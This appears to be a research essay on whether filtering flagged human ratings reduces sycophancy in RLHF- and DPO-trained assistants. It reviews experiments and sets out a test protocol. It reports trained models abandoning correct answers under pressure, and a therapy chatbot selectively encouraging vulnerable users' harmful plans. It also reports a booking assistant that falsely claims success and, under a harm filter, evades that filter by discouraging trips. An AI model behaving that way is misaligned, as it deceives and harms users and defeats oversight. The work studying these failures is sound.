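Any treatment of flagged ratings will change the assistant only if it changes the reward model's scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when a bias in ratings makes a model more agreeable after training than before. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an assistant on a reward learned from people's ratings. The analysis covers messages in which the user reveals a false belief, and it divides the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that don't.

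Only mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, can make the learned reward favor agreement. The bias in the ratings is the average over mixed pairs of the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that people choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices exactly, this bias equals the agreeing answers' average lead in the learned reward. If the formula is only approximate, a lead is guaranteed only when the bias is larger than the formula's error.

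Counting wins can give a different result from averaging log-odds. Suppose the agreeing answer has a 60% chance of winning in 90% of the mixed pairs and a 2% chance in the rest, perhaps because agreeing is dangerous there. It wins 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds are slightly below zero, so the correcting answer gets a slightly higher reward on average.

The next step is from scores to behaviour. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely but penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the result is

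π_trained(y) ∝ π_start(y) × exp(β r(y)),

where π(y) is the probability of answer y. Here β measures optimization pressure, meaning how hard training pushes towards high scores. (The β in the DPO formula works the other way, so a larger value there keeps the model closer to its start.) Agreement with the false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(βr) than correcting ones. Under weak pressure, this amounts to having a higher average score.

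The same ratings can produce more agreement when optimization pressure, β, is higher. If every agreeing answer scores d points above every correcting one, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(βd). Suppose a model starts by agreeing with false beliefs 30% of the time and d is 0.36, as Chatbot Arena's overall gap would imply. After training, it agrees 38% of the time at β = 1, 72% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10.

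Real scores vary within each group, and strong optimization pressure gives the highest ones far more influence. A few flattering answers with very high scores could therefore make the model more agreeable even if agreeing answers score no better on average. If the starting model almost never agrees with a particular false belief, it will still rarely agree with it under modest pressure.

Shapira and colleagues checked part of this on factual questions with a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user added. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the kept answer agreed with the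 user more often on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less often on the others.

These reward models favoured responses that corrected the user on most prompts. The test used quiz questions with remarks such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", so it provides little evidence about distressed users or moral disputes, where good corrections may be harder to recognise.

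### The reward correction, and what a filter has to change

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that leaves the ratings alone. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λ, where λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If agreeing answers all lead by d points, λ equals d and the penalty cancels the lead exactly. If they have no advantage, the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that this model stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all models that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model does.

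Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all false beliefs, because calculating a separate one for each prompt would be impractical. Either version requires a way to recognise false beliefs during training and a reliable detector of agreement. The detector will make mistakes, and the model may learn to exploit them, for example by endorsing the user through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction themselves. It also only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that agreed with 40% of false beliefs after SFT would still do so.

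Their analysis implies that the filter has to reduce the lead of answers that agree with the user to zero or below when the user is wrong, and should leave that lead alone when the user is right.

A context filter is badly suited to down-weighting or deleting ratings. In the idealised theory, the scores for each conversation depend only on how people chose in that conversation. Halving the weight of all those choices leaves their ratio unchanged, so the scores don't change either. Down-weighting works in practice only because a real reward model has limited data and applies what it learns in one conversation to others. Deletion relies on this even more, since the model then has to score answers to distressed users using what it learned from conversations with calm ones.

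### A worked example of dilution

Even if the reward model learns just one overall preference for agreement, removing the flagged pairs may reduce that preference only modestly. In this example, the overall agreeability gap of 8.6 points matches Chatbot Arena's, and all other inputs are assumptions. Flagged pairs make up 20% of the data and have a gap of 20 points, while the rest have a gap of 5.75 points (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5.75 = 8.6). The imperfect detector in the table finds 70% of the pairs it should flag and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

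| Treatment | Total weight left | Agreeability gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.6 |
| Half weight, perfect detector | 90% | 7.3 |
| Removal, perfect detector | 80% | 5.75 |
| Half weight, imperfect detector | 89% | 7.8 |
| Removal, imperfect detector | 78% | 6.8 |

The imperfect detector discards 22% of the data, with 14% flagged correctly and 8% flagged by mistake. The remaining ratings are 6% of the original data with a gap of 20 and 72% with a gap of 5.75, so the average gap is (0.06 × 20 + 0.72 × 5.75) / 0.78, or about 6.8. Discarding 22% of the ratings reduces the gap by about a fifth.

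Removing all the emotional conversations and no others does better, but still leaves two-thirds of the gap. Removal would eliminate the gap only if the flagged fifth of the data had a gap of 43 points and the rest had none. Filtering helps less if emotional conversations are rarer. If they made up 5% of the data and had the same gap of 20 points, the other 95% would have a gap of 8.0 points, the smallest that filtering out emotional conversations could achieve.

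Optimization pressure can then undo much of the gain from filtering. If the share of ties stays the same, reducing the gap from 8.6 to 5.75 reduces the lead from about 0.36 points to 0.24. The model that started at 30% agreement would now reach 59% instead of 72% at β = 5, and 83% instead of 94% at β = 10, so training would still make it much more agreeable.

These figures include pairs in which agreement was deserved, so a developer should repeat the calculation with its own numbers, counting only the pairs in which agreement was undeserved.

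### What the reward model learns from the remaining ratings

Even sound ratings from calm users can teach a reward model to favor agreement, because agreement with the user is easier to detect than whether the user is right. The model would then also favor agreement in the kind of conversation the filter removed, where no ratings are left to correct it.

Some unflagged ratings will also be wrong. A user who quietly believes that the Great Wall is visible from space may prefer an answer that confirms this because that answer looks correct. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement and distinguish it from preferring an answer that feels supportive. A filter on users' emotions doesn't address self-agreement, and a filter on strong beliefs catches it only if the user sounds certain.

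Balancing the two sides of a debate doesn't solve the problem either. Supporters of rent control may rate praise for it highly, while opponents rate criticism highly. Equal numbers of both would leave the reward model with no overall preference for either side, but it could still learn to score answers higher when they agree with the user.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that these biases are strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers, as with thumbs ratings. If they are right, a developer might do better to have other people re-rate a sample of the flagged conversations than to delete the flagged conversations. Independent raters would be less likely to share the user's mistake, though they might still favour the kinder answer.

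### Screening in public pipelines

Two public pipelines build training data from users' reactions in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Both screen out several kinds of bad feedback, but their documented steps do not check for the user's distress, strong beliefs or self-assessments.

WildFeedback, Shi and colleagues' pipeline, mainly screens for safety. It uses a moderation tool and a prompt that instructs the model writing the preferred answers to keep them safe. Shi and colleagues were worried about users who ask for "unfiltered" answers. They admit that their method isn't foolproof and leave better filtering of such "spurious preferences" to future research.

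Their nine signs of satisfaction could even work against an emotional filter, because one of them is the user sharing personal details. A user who responds to a flattering answer by describing her divorce might therefore count as satisfied.

WildReward, from Peng and colleagues, screens more for unclear feedback. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The pipeline sorts reactions into five levels, treats a reaction as neutral without strong evidence otherwise, and leaves most neutral ones out of training. It keeps about 12,310 of them because the user had reacted positively to a nearby answer on the same topic.

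WildReward's check on complaints about refusals comes closest to a filter against agreement bias, since it tests whether the user's displeasure was justified. But it covers only refusals. If the man with the cycle lane theory told the assistant it was wrong to doubt him, WildReward could record a sound answer as an error. A natural next step would be to extend the check to users' corrections, though it's harder to judge whether a correction was justified.

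OpenAI has been less specific about how it limits user ratings. After the GPT-4o episode, it defended thumbs ratings as often useful, arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would change what ratings measure but not which conversations they come from. This could help with advice that users come to regret, but it would do less about false claims that they still believe.

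## What filtering has done to agreement bias in experiments

No published experiment appears to have directly tested a filter on users' distress, opinions or self-assessments. In the closest experiments, one team removed the preference pairs that seemed most responsible for a model abandoning correct answers, but this had little effect. Another team removed conversations in which a model behaved harmfully towards simulated users, which helped on some tasks and backfired on others.

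### How OLMo 3 learned to back down

Blank and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether filtering reduces agreement bias. They tested OLMo-3-7B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The model changed correct answers to wrong ones 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

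The DPO data contained almost no examples resembling this behaviour. Users can object to an answer only in multi-turn conversations, which made up 4% of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs. Keyword searches and a language model narrowed these down to 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In those, the user typically wanted the model to update facts it had missed, and both answers in the pair did so.

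The team also checked whether the data rewarded agreement in general, as Shapira and colleagues' theory would suggest. A language model scored every pair of answers without knowing which was preferred. About 5.9% of the preferred answers agreed with a view the user had expressed, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a premise, it was preferred 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true.

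These data are excellent by the standards of the audits of human ratings, because the preferred answers agreed with users who were right and disagreed with users who were wrong. A developer who audited the pairs for undeserved agreement would have found little reason to filter them. Yet training on them more than doubled the rate at which the model gave up correct answers.

### The models that wrote the answers

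The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In 125,000 of the pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. In another 125,000, a GPT judge chose the preferred and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 models. Training on the Qwen pairs alone made OLMo 3 back down more often than training on the full dataset did, while training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half the full dataset's increase.

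Blank and colleagues gave the two Qwen models the same test. When challenged, Qwen3-32B gave up 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B gave up 0.6%. They then retrained OLMo 3 on answers from 15 pairings of these teacher models. The table shows six of the pairings, with each teacher's rate in brackets. Before DPO, OLMo 3 gave up 12.5% of its correct answers when challenged.

| Teacher for preferred answers | Teacher for rejected answers | OLMo 3's rate after DPO |
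|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

The ratio between how often the two teachers give in matters more than the preferred teacher's own rate. Llama-3.1-8B gives in far more often than Qwen3-32B, but it produced a firmer student than Qwen3-32B did when paired with Qwen3-0.6B, because the model it was paired with also gives in fairly often. The logarithm of the ratio accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

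DPO's implicit reward helps explain this. If teacher C writes every preferred answer and teacher R writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)),

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that each teacher would write answer y. An answer scores well for being more typical of C than of R, whatever the subject. Two accurate explanations of photosynthesis can therefore push the student towards C's habits in general, and one of Qwen3-32B's habits is to back down more often than Qwen3-0.6B does. It's still unclear what in the answers carries that habit.

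Six alternatives to DPO that also contrast preferred with rejected answers produced similar results, raising OLMo 3's rate to between 32% and 45%. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers raised it to just 21%, so the contrast seems to cause much of the effect.

Swapping the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B wrote the preferred answers, cut the rate to 0.6%. This result is good evidence about the cause, but swapping the labels is a poor remedy. The swapped model's accuracy on the full set of test questions was 39%, down from 56% after SFT, although some of that loss came from long answers that the test cut off before the model chose an option. The model also still gave in 82% of the time when the challenge named a specific wrong option.

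### Removing up to 60,000 pairs

To look for the pairs responsible, Blank and colleagues used a method from Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. It starts with test questions that the model answers differently before and after DPO. The average difference in internal activity between the new answers and the old ones gives a direction, v_behaviour, that represents the change. Each training pair d gets a direction of its own, v_d, which is the activity for its preferred answer minus the activity for its rejected one. The score of a pair is the cosine similarity between the two:

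score(d) = (v_behaviour · v_d) / (‖v_behaviour‖ ‖v_d‖).

A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model in the direction it moved. A score near 0 means the pair's push is unrelated to that movement, and a negative score means the pair pushes the model in the opposite direction. The developer removes the highest-scoring pairs and reruns DPO from the SFT model.

The method had worked well on a different problem. After DPO, an earlier model, OLMo 2, sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri removed some of the 378,341 pairs in its training data and retrained it. The table gives the rate of harmful answers, which was 7.6% without filtering.

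| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Internal activity | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Estimated influence on training | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Language model's rating of toxicity | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The influence method, LESS, uses a model's gradients (the directions in which training adjusts it) to estimate how much each pair contributes to the behaviour. It worked better than the activity method for small removals and worse for the largest. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the activity method cut harmful answers by 63% without reducing the model's scores for mathematics or following instructions. But a simpler method, in which a language model compared the toxicity of the two answers in each pair, cut harmful answers by 54% by removing less than 1% of the data.

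Filtering worked there because the data contained identifiable mistakes. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it. Switching the labels of 30,000 pairs worked even better, with a 78% cut, but the math score fell from 72.5% to about 68%.

When Blank and colleagues applied the activity method to OLMo 3's tendency to back down, removing as many as 60,000 pairs had only a weak effect. They measured the new answers' activity in the DPO model and the old answers' activity in the SFT model, but Xiao and Aranguri had found that running both through the SFT model worked better. With that version, Blank and colleagues might have found more of the responsible pairs.

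Their other results suggest that there were few such pairs to find. They trained OLMo 3 on random samples of the Qwen pairs:

| Random pairs used for DPO | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Any 75,000 of the 260,000 pairs in the DPO dataset produce roughly the same agreement bias as the whole dataset. Blank and colleagues estimate that a developer could delete over 70% of the dataset without changing the bias. Removing 60,000 pairs leaves 200,000, which is more than enough to teach the bias unless the removed pairs were unusually important.

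They also tried logit-linear selection, which gives the model an instruction to yield to social pressure and finds the pairs whose preferred answers become more probable relative to the rejected ones. With OLMo 3's usual training settings, training on the top 25,000 pairs made the model no more likely to back down than training on 25,000 random pairs, and removing the top pairs didn't help.

A context filter would probably have failed on these data too. If the habit comes as much from pairs about history homework and broken code as from any others, removing the emotional conversations would leave most of it in place. But the result doesn't hold for all preference data. In Tulu 2.5, a dataset that didn't rely on one strong and one weak teacher, logit-linear selection did find pairs that made a model more sycophantic than random pairs did.

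### Two measurements of the same model

Yang and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 before and after DPO. Their three measures of sycophancy rose by 2 to 4 points, while Blank and colleagues found a rise of 19 points. The wording of the challenge makes a large difference, so the two results are less contradictory than they look.

In the 11 challenges behind the 19-point rise, the user says that an answer is wrong, or might be, without suggesting another. When Blank and colleagues used six challenges that named a wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?", OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. The rate after SFT was already so high that DPO could hardly raise it. DPO mainly taught the model to give in to objections that don't suggest another answer, which it had previously resisted.

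The closest of Yang and colleagues' three tests also used strong pressure, including appeals to authority and citations, and OLMo 3 already did badly on it after SFT. Many of its questions were probably harder than Blank and colleagues' questions, which all 49 models in that study could answer. The other two tests don't measure whether a model abandons a fact.

Both studies found that DPO made Tülu 3 slightly firmer, with Blank and colleagues measuring a fall from 11.4% to 7.0%. But when they repeated Tülu 3's DPO stage with answers from the two Qwen teachers, the rate rose to 27%. The earlier fall therefore reflects Tülu 3's particular data more than DPO itself.

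Some of OLMo 3's agreement came from neither SFT nor preference data. The largest rise on Yang and colleagues' test of agreement with opinions was 11.7 points, and it came in the final stage of training, which rewards the model for answers that a program can verify. Filtering ratings would not directly affect that stage.

### Whether human ratings behave the same way

There are good reasons to doubt that the failure on OLMo 3's data carries over to human ratings. There, no upset user chose the preferred answers, and the preferred and rejected answers barely differed in how much they agreed with users. In the human datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited, the preferred answers did agree more, a signal they describe as localised to particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions to raters. A filter could find those ratings, but no one seems to have tested whether removing them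 changes the trained model.

How a company collects its ratings also affects whether a model can learn a consistent contrast between two teachers. It could learn one if users compare answers from different models, as they usually do in Chatbot Arena, but not if they give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to a single assistant.

Suppose model A abandons 20% of its correct answers when challenged and model B abandons 10%. Users prefer A's answer in 70% of comparisons, purely because A writes better. The winning answers come from models with an average rate of 17% (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10), and the losing answers from models with an average rate of 13%. A model trained on these choices may learn to back down slightly more often, even if every user was calm and every choice was sensible. The logarithm of the ratio of these averages is about 0.27, compared with 3.1 for the two Qwen models, so the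 effect should be much smaller.

A developer can make the same calculation from its own records before building a filter for emotional conversations. If the winners' average rate is well above the losers', Blank and colleagues recommend choosing source models with more similar rates. Removing all answers from certain models may work better than removing individual pairs. Xiao and Aranguri cut OLMo 2's rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 1.2% by dropping every pair from four models that had supplied a disproportionate share of the problematic preferred answers.

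### Training on simulated users' ratings

An older experiment simulated users more like those the filter is meant for. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Another language model generated the users' messages and ratings. In each of many rounds, the assistant held a batch of conversations and was then trained on the ratings.

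In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. At first, all of them rated the chatbot highly for supporting the plan, and within a few rounds it began to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then made the test more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice.

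Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to encourage those users while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. The harm showed little sign of fading as the share of such users fell. It also didn't depend on gullibility, because the assistant learned to recognise other differences between the two groups. The assistant trained with 2% of such users scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy.

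This is the best experimental argument for a context filter. If a small, recognisable group supplies all the ratings that reward a harmful behaviour, deleting those ratings should remove the incentive to learn it. The assistant started out behaving well with these users, so losing their ratings would do little harm. The danger is smaller with paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and can't tailor its behaviour to them.

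Williams and colleagues did not test such a filter, but their results suggest that it would need to be very thorough. A filter that caught 70% of the vulnerable users would reduce their share from 2% to about 0.6%. In a million ratings, roughly 6,000 would still reward the harmful behaviour, which may be enough for a model to learn from. The experiment doesn't show how small the share would have to be for the effect to disappear.

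The simulation also can't show how many real users rate answers this way, because the researchers wrote the flaw into the simulated users' instructions. They argue that a small minority of such users is plausible and would be enough. OpenAI's later trouble with thumbs ratings in GPT-4o and the unusually high approval that users gave to risky conversations with Claude are both consistent with this warning, but neither shows that vulnerable users were responsible.

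### Vetoing bad examples

Williams and colleagues tested a response filter that removed conversations in which GPT-4o-mini judged the assistant's behaviour harmful. They tried three versions, which used a general instruction, a set of written principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they kept the flagged conversations but used them as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently the best.

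In the therapy conversations and a set of political ones, the judge filtered much of the harmful behaviour out of the training data, but the assistant still learned to behave harmfully. It seems to have learned this from borderline conversations that the judge let through. If users give higher ratings to slightly more encouraging answers, a model can learn that more encouragement is better and become more encouraging than any example it trained on.

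The other failure involved a booking assistant whose tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Without a filter, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This also avoided the bad ratings that came from admitting an error, and it was harder for the judge to recognise as harmful.

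A context filter doesn't assess the model's answers, so the model can't get round it by rewording them. Borderline cases are still a problem, though. A distress filter with a high threshold would keep ratings from mildly upset users, and if those users slightly favour undeserved agreement, the model could learn to give it to more upset users too.

Adding safety data worked no better. When Williams and colleagues mixed in HH-RLHF and another safety dataset, the assistant still learned much of the harmful behaviour, even when the two datasets made up 75% of the training data. But its scores on sycophancy tests improved. Diluting bad ratings with good ones may therefore teach a model to behave well only in conversations that resemble those the good ratings came from.

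### Screening data with persona vectors

All these filters need either a known behaviour to trace or a judge that recognises bad answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed using persona vectors to screen data before training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, software can find this direction from a written description of the trait. The developer then measures how far the model's activity on a training example differs from its usual activity along that direction. A large difference suggests that training on the example would strengthen the trait.

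A developer could compare preferred and rejected answers in this way to find pairs that reward sycophancy, without judging each user's mood. No one appears to have published results from screening human ratings this way, retraining a model and measuring how readily it agrees with users.

The direction may also pick up something other than undeserved agreement. Yang and colleagues scored training data on a similar sycophancy direction. The highest-scoring data tended to contain subjective writing, named people and cheerful words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while drier and more factual text scored lowest. A screen based on such a direction might remove a warm answer that corrects the user and keep a dry one that agrees with a mistake.

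Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found a further limit in *Knowingly Wrong*. They trained a model on false versions of 12 recent news facts, using two datasets for each. In the first, the answers came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood. In the second, they came from a model that had read a coherent account of a world in which it was true. Both datasets taught the same falsehood, but for 11 of the 12 facts, the first made the trained model more misaligned, meaning it gave more harmful or otherwise concerning answers to unrelated questions.

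Persona vectors for eight traits, including dishonesty and manipulativeness, detected that both datasets contained falsehoods but gave them similar scores, so they didn't show which would do more damage. Ordinary content filters were even less useful. One safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, although it and a language model judge caught between 76% and 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

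Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained their models to imitate answers rather than to learn from preferences, and they didn't measure sycophancy. Their result is still relevant because OLMo 3's preference data, like their training data, looked harmless but had a harmful effect. They also point out that persona vectors only detect traits that someone has thought to look for.

### Penalising agreement in the reward

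A developer can also leave the ratings alone and change the reward, as in the correction that Shapira and colleagues derived but did not test. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested a related approach. They turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 separate criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored each answer on these criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum:

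r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉,

where s is an answer's score on a criterion and w is the weight of that criterion. They estimated the starting weights from AI models' rankings of answers, then changed individual weights by hand.

To score sycophancy, the researchers removed the user's opinion from the message, generated new answers and checked whether the substance had changed. This avoids counting deserved agreement as sycophancy. For example, an assistant that would call a poem weak whether or not the user liked it isn't being sycophantic when it agrees with a user who disliked the poem.

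The starting weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3, so the reward favoured sycophancy even though the principles explicitly discourage it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. An ordinary reward model could also favour sycophancy, but the developer would have no such weight to inspect.

Gaebler and colleagues then made the weight increasingly negative. For each prompt, they picked the answer with the highest reward from a fixed set and trained the model to imitate it. In the test, the model rated the same text twice on a five-point scale, once after the user had said they liked it and once after the user had said they disliked it. In all three models, stronger penalties reduced the difference between the two ratings. Training used only poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement extended to written arguments. Some difference remained, partly because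 the scorer sometimes mistakenly gave the more sycophantic answer a better score.

This is better evidence of reducing agreement bias than there is for any filter so far. The penalty also works in calm conversations, where a context filter has no effect, and it keeps any information in the ratings about clarity and tact. The test most resembles the case of the student with her short story, but these users said only whether they liked a text. None of them was distressed or defending a belief about their own life.

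The experiment also doesn't show how well a penalty would offset a bias in real users' ratings, because AI models supplied the preferences. Gaebler and colleagues chose from existing answers instead of using reinforcement learning, in which a model can search for answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes. The penalty wouldn't apply to any form of flattery that the criteria miss, and a model trained to score well might turn to it, much as the booking assistant stopped lying and began to discourage the trip.

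## Testing a filter before relying on it

A developer can test a context filter by training the same model on four versions of the ratings and comparing how the trained models behave. The filter passes if it reduces inappropriate agreement more than randomly deleting the same number of ratings does, without making the model contradict users who are right.

### Four versions of the ratings

| Version | Ratings used in training | What comparing it with the filtered version shows |
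|---|---|---|
| Full | All of them | The total effect of the filter, including the effect of having less data |
| Filtered | All except the flagged ones | – |
| Randomly reduced | All except an equal number chosen at random | Whether it matters which ratings the filter removes |
| Rebalanced | All of them, weighted by claim validity | Whether checking users' claims works better than judging their state |

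Comparing only the full and filtered versions could easily mislead. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, OLMo 3 abandoned 33% of its correct answers after DPO on 100,000 random pairs, and 27% after DPO on 50,000. Any filter that halved that dataset would have seemed to reduce the bias by about six points, even if it chose pairs at random. Comparing the filtered version with the randomly reduced one rules out dataset size as the explanation.

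Differences in topic could also explain an improvement. A distress filter will probably remove many conversations about relationships and health, while random deletion mostly removes requests for things like code and recipes. A stricter control would delete unflagged conversations with the same mix of topics and lengths as the flagged ones. If the filtered version still does better than this control, the users' emotional state is a more likely reason.

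The rebalanced version down-weights only the ratings that favour agreement with invalid claims. If it works as well as the filter, the filter was probably just an indirect way of catching doubtful claims.

Everything else about training should stay the same, including the starting SFT model and the optimization pressure. When Gaebler and colleagues tested their sycophancy penalty, they kept the prompts, candidate answers and training procedure fixed and changed only the reward.

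It makes sense to compare the four reward models first, because this takes much less compute than training assistants. The developer uses each reward model to score the same set of answer pairs, in which one answer agrees with a false claim and the other corrects it. If the reward models trained on the filtered and randomly reduced data favour agreement equally, the assistants trained on them are unlikely to differ much.

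The assistants need enough training for a difference to appear. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, giving judges opposite instructions produced a gap in inappropriate agreement of only 0.3 points after 10 training steps. The gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

Each version also needs several training runs, because two runs on the same data can produce different models. When Xiao and Aranguri deleted pairs at random, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%, with no clear trend as they deleted more. If each version is trained only once, a rate one percentage point lower with filtered data than with randomly reduced data is therefore weak evidence that the filter works.

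### Why a single agreement score misleads

Suppose the test has 1,000 messages, of which 800 contain a true claim and 200 a false one. The next table compares a model trained on the full data with two hypothetical models trained on filtered data. For simplicity, each model either agrees with a claim or challenges it.

| | Full data | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims it agrees with | 760 of 800 | 640 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
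| False claims it agrees with | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Overall agreement | 86% | 74% | 80% |
| Inappropriate agreement | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Inappropriate pushback | 5% | 20% | 5% |

Only filter B works, although filter A reduces overall agreement twice as much. Filter A doesn't reduce the model's agreement with false claims, and it makes the model contradict four times as many users who are right. Because most of the claims are true, the easiest way for a model to lower its overall agreement score is to disagree with users more often, even when they are right.

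The developer should report inappropriate agreement as a share of the claims that needed correction, and inappropriate pushback as a share of the valid claims. The test set needs enough of both kinds of claim. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a simple way to get them for factual questions, by writing two messages for each trivia question, one from a user who believes the right answer and one from a user who believes a wrong one.

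A third message that states no opinion is also useful, because a model that gets the plain question wrong may agree with a user's wrong answer out of ignorance rather than deference. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses all three kinds of message to test a model trained on arithmetic problems. In the training examples, the user gave the correct answer and the model confirmed it. Although none of this agreement was undeserved, the model learned to confirm wrong answers too. The sound ratings that remain after filtering could likewise teach a model to agree with users who are wrong.

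Some answers neither agree with a user's wrong belief nor correct it, and a test that counts only wrong answers will miss them. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) added an instruction against sycophancy to questions that included a user's wrong belief. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 21.8% of DeepSeek's previously correct answers and 20.9% of Doubao's became uncertain. The change came from a prompt rather than from training, but a model trained on filtered data could become evasive in the same way.

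General accuracy needs a separate check, since deleting ratings may remove useful information about things the filter wasn't meant to affect. Gaebler and colleagues checked this with MMLU, which tests knowledge, and IFEval, which tests instruction following. Scores stayed broadly stable as the researchers changed the reward, although some of the trained models scored lower than the models they started from.

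### Changing only the opinion or the mood

The rates above don't show whether the user's opinion or mood caused the answer. To test that, the developer needs pairs of messages that differ only in the user's opinion or only in their mood. For opinions, the developer can reuse Gaebler and colleagues' test, in which the student's short story should get the same rating whether the user says they like or dislike it.

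The average difference between the two ratings measures how far the model follows the user. But if some ratings move towards the user's opinion and others move away from it, the average can be close to zero even though the opinion has a large effect. The share of ratings that changed at all is therefore also worth reporting.

To test the effect of mood, a tester could send the man's question about kidney beans with and without the sentence about his mother's death. The reply to the version that mentions her death should probably be gentler, but both replies should tell him to boil the beans, so the grader has to score substance and tone separately. Each pair also needs a version about lentils, which don't need the same warning, so that a model that always gives warnings doesn't pass.

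Mood should sometimes change the advice. A woman who has been crying for an hour may need advice to sleep before writing to her family, while a calm woman may not. So people should check each pair beforehand and keep only those in which the right answer is the same in both moods.

All four models need the same limit on reply length. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the balance between abandoning correct answers and fixing wrong ones depends on how much a model can write before it answers.

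A model that can reason before answering needs to be tested both with reasoning on and with it off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained such a model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers showed no effect until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Testing only with reasoning on could likewise hide a filter's bad effects, or its lack of good ones.

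### Separate results for flagged and unflagged conversations

If 5% of the test conversations are of the kind the filter flags, and inappropriate agreement falls by 10 points in those, the overall rate falls by only half a point. Kaplan ran into this problem in a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, where two shifted clearly but the overall score didn't move.

The developer should report results separately for conversations with distress, with strong beliefs, with self-assessments, and with none of these. A filter could help with one kind of conversation and do harm in another. Harm is most likely in self-assessments, where some annotators gave flattery lower ratings.

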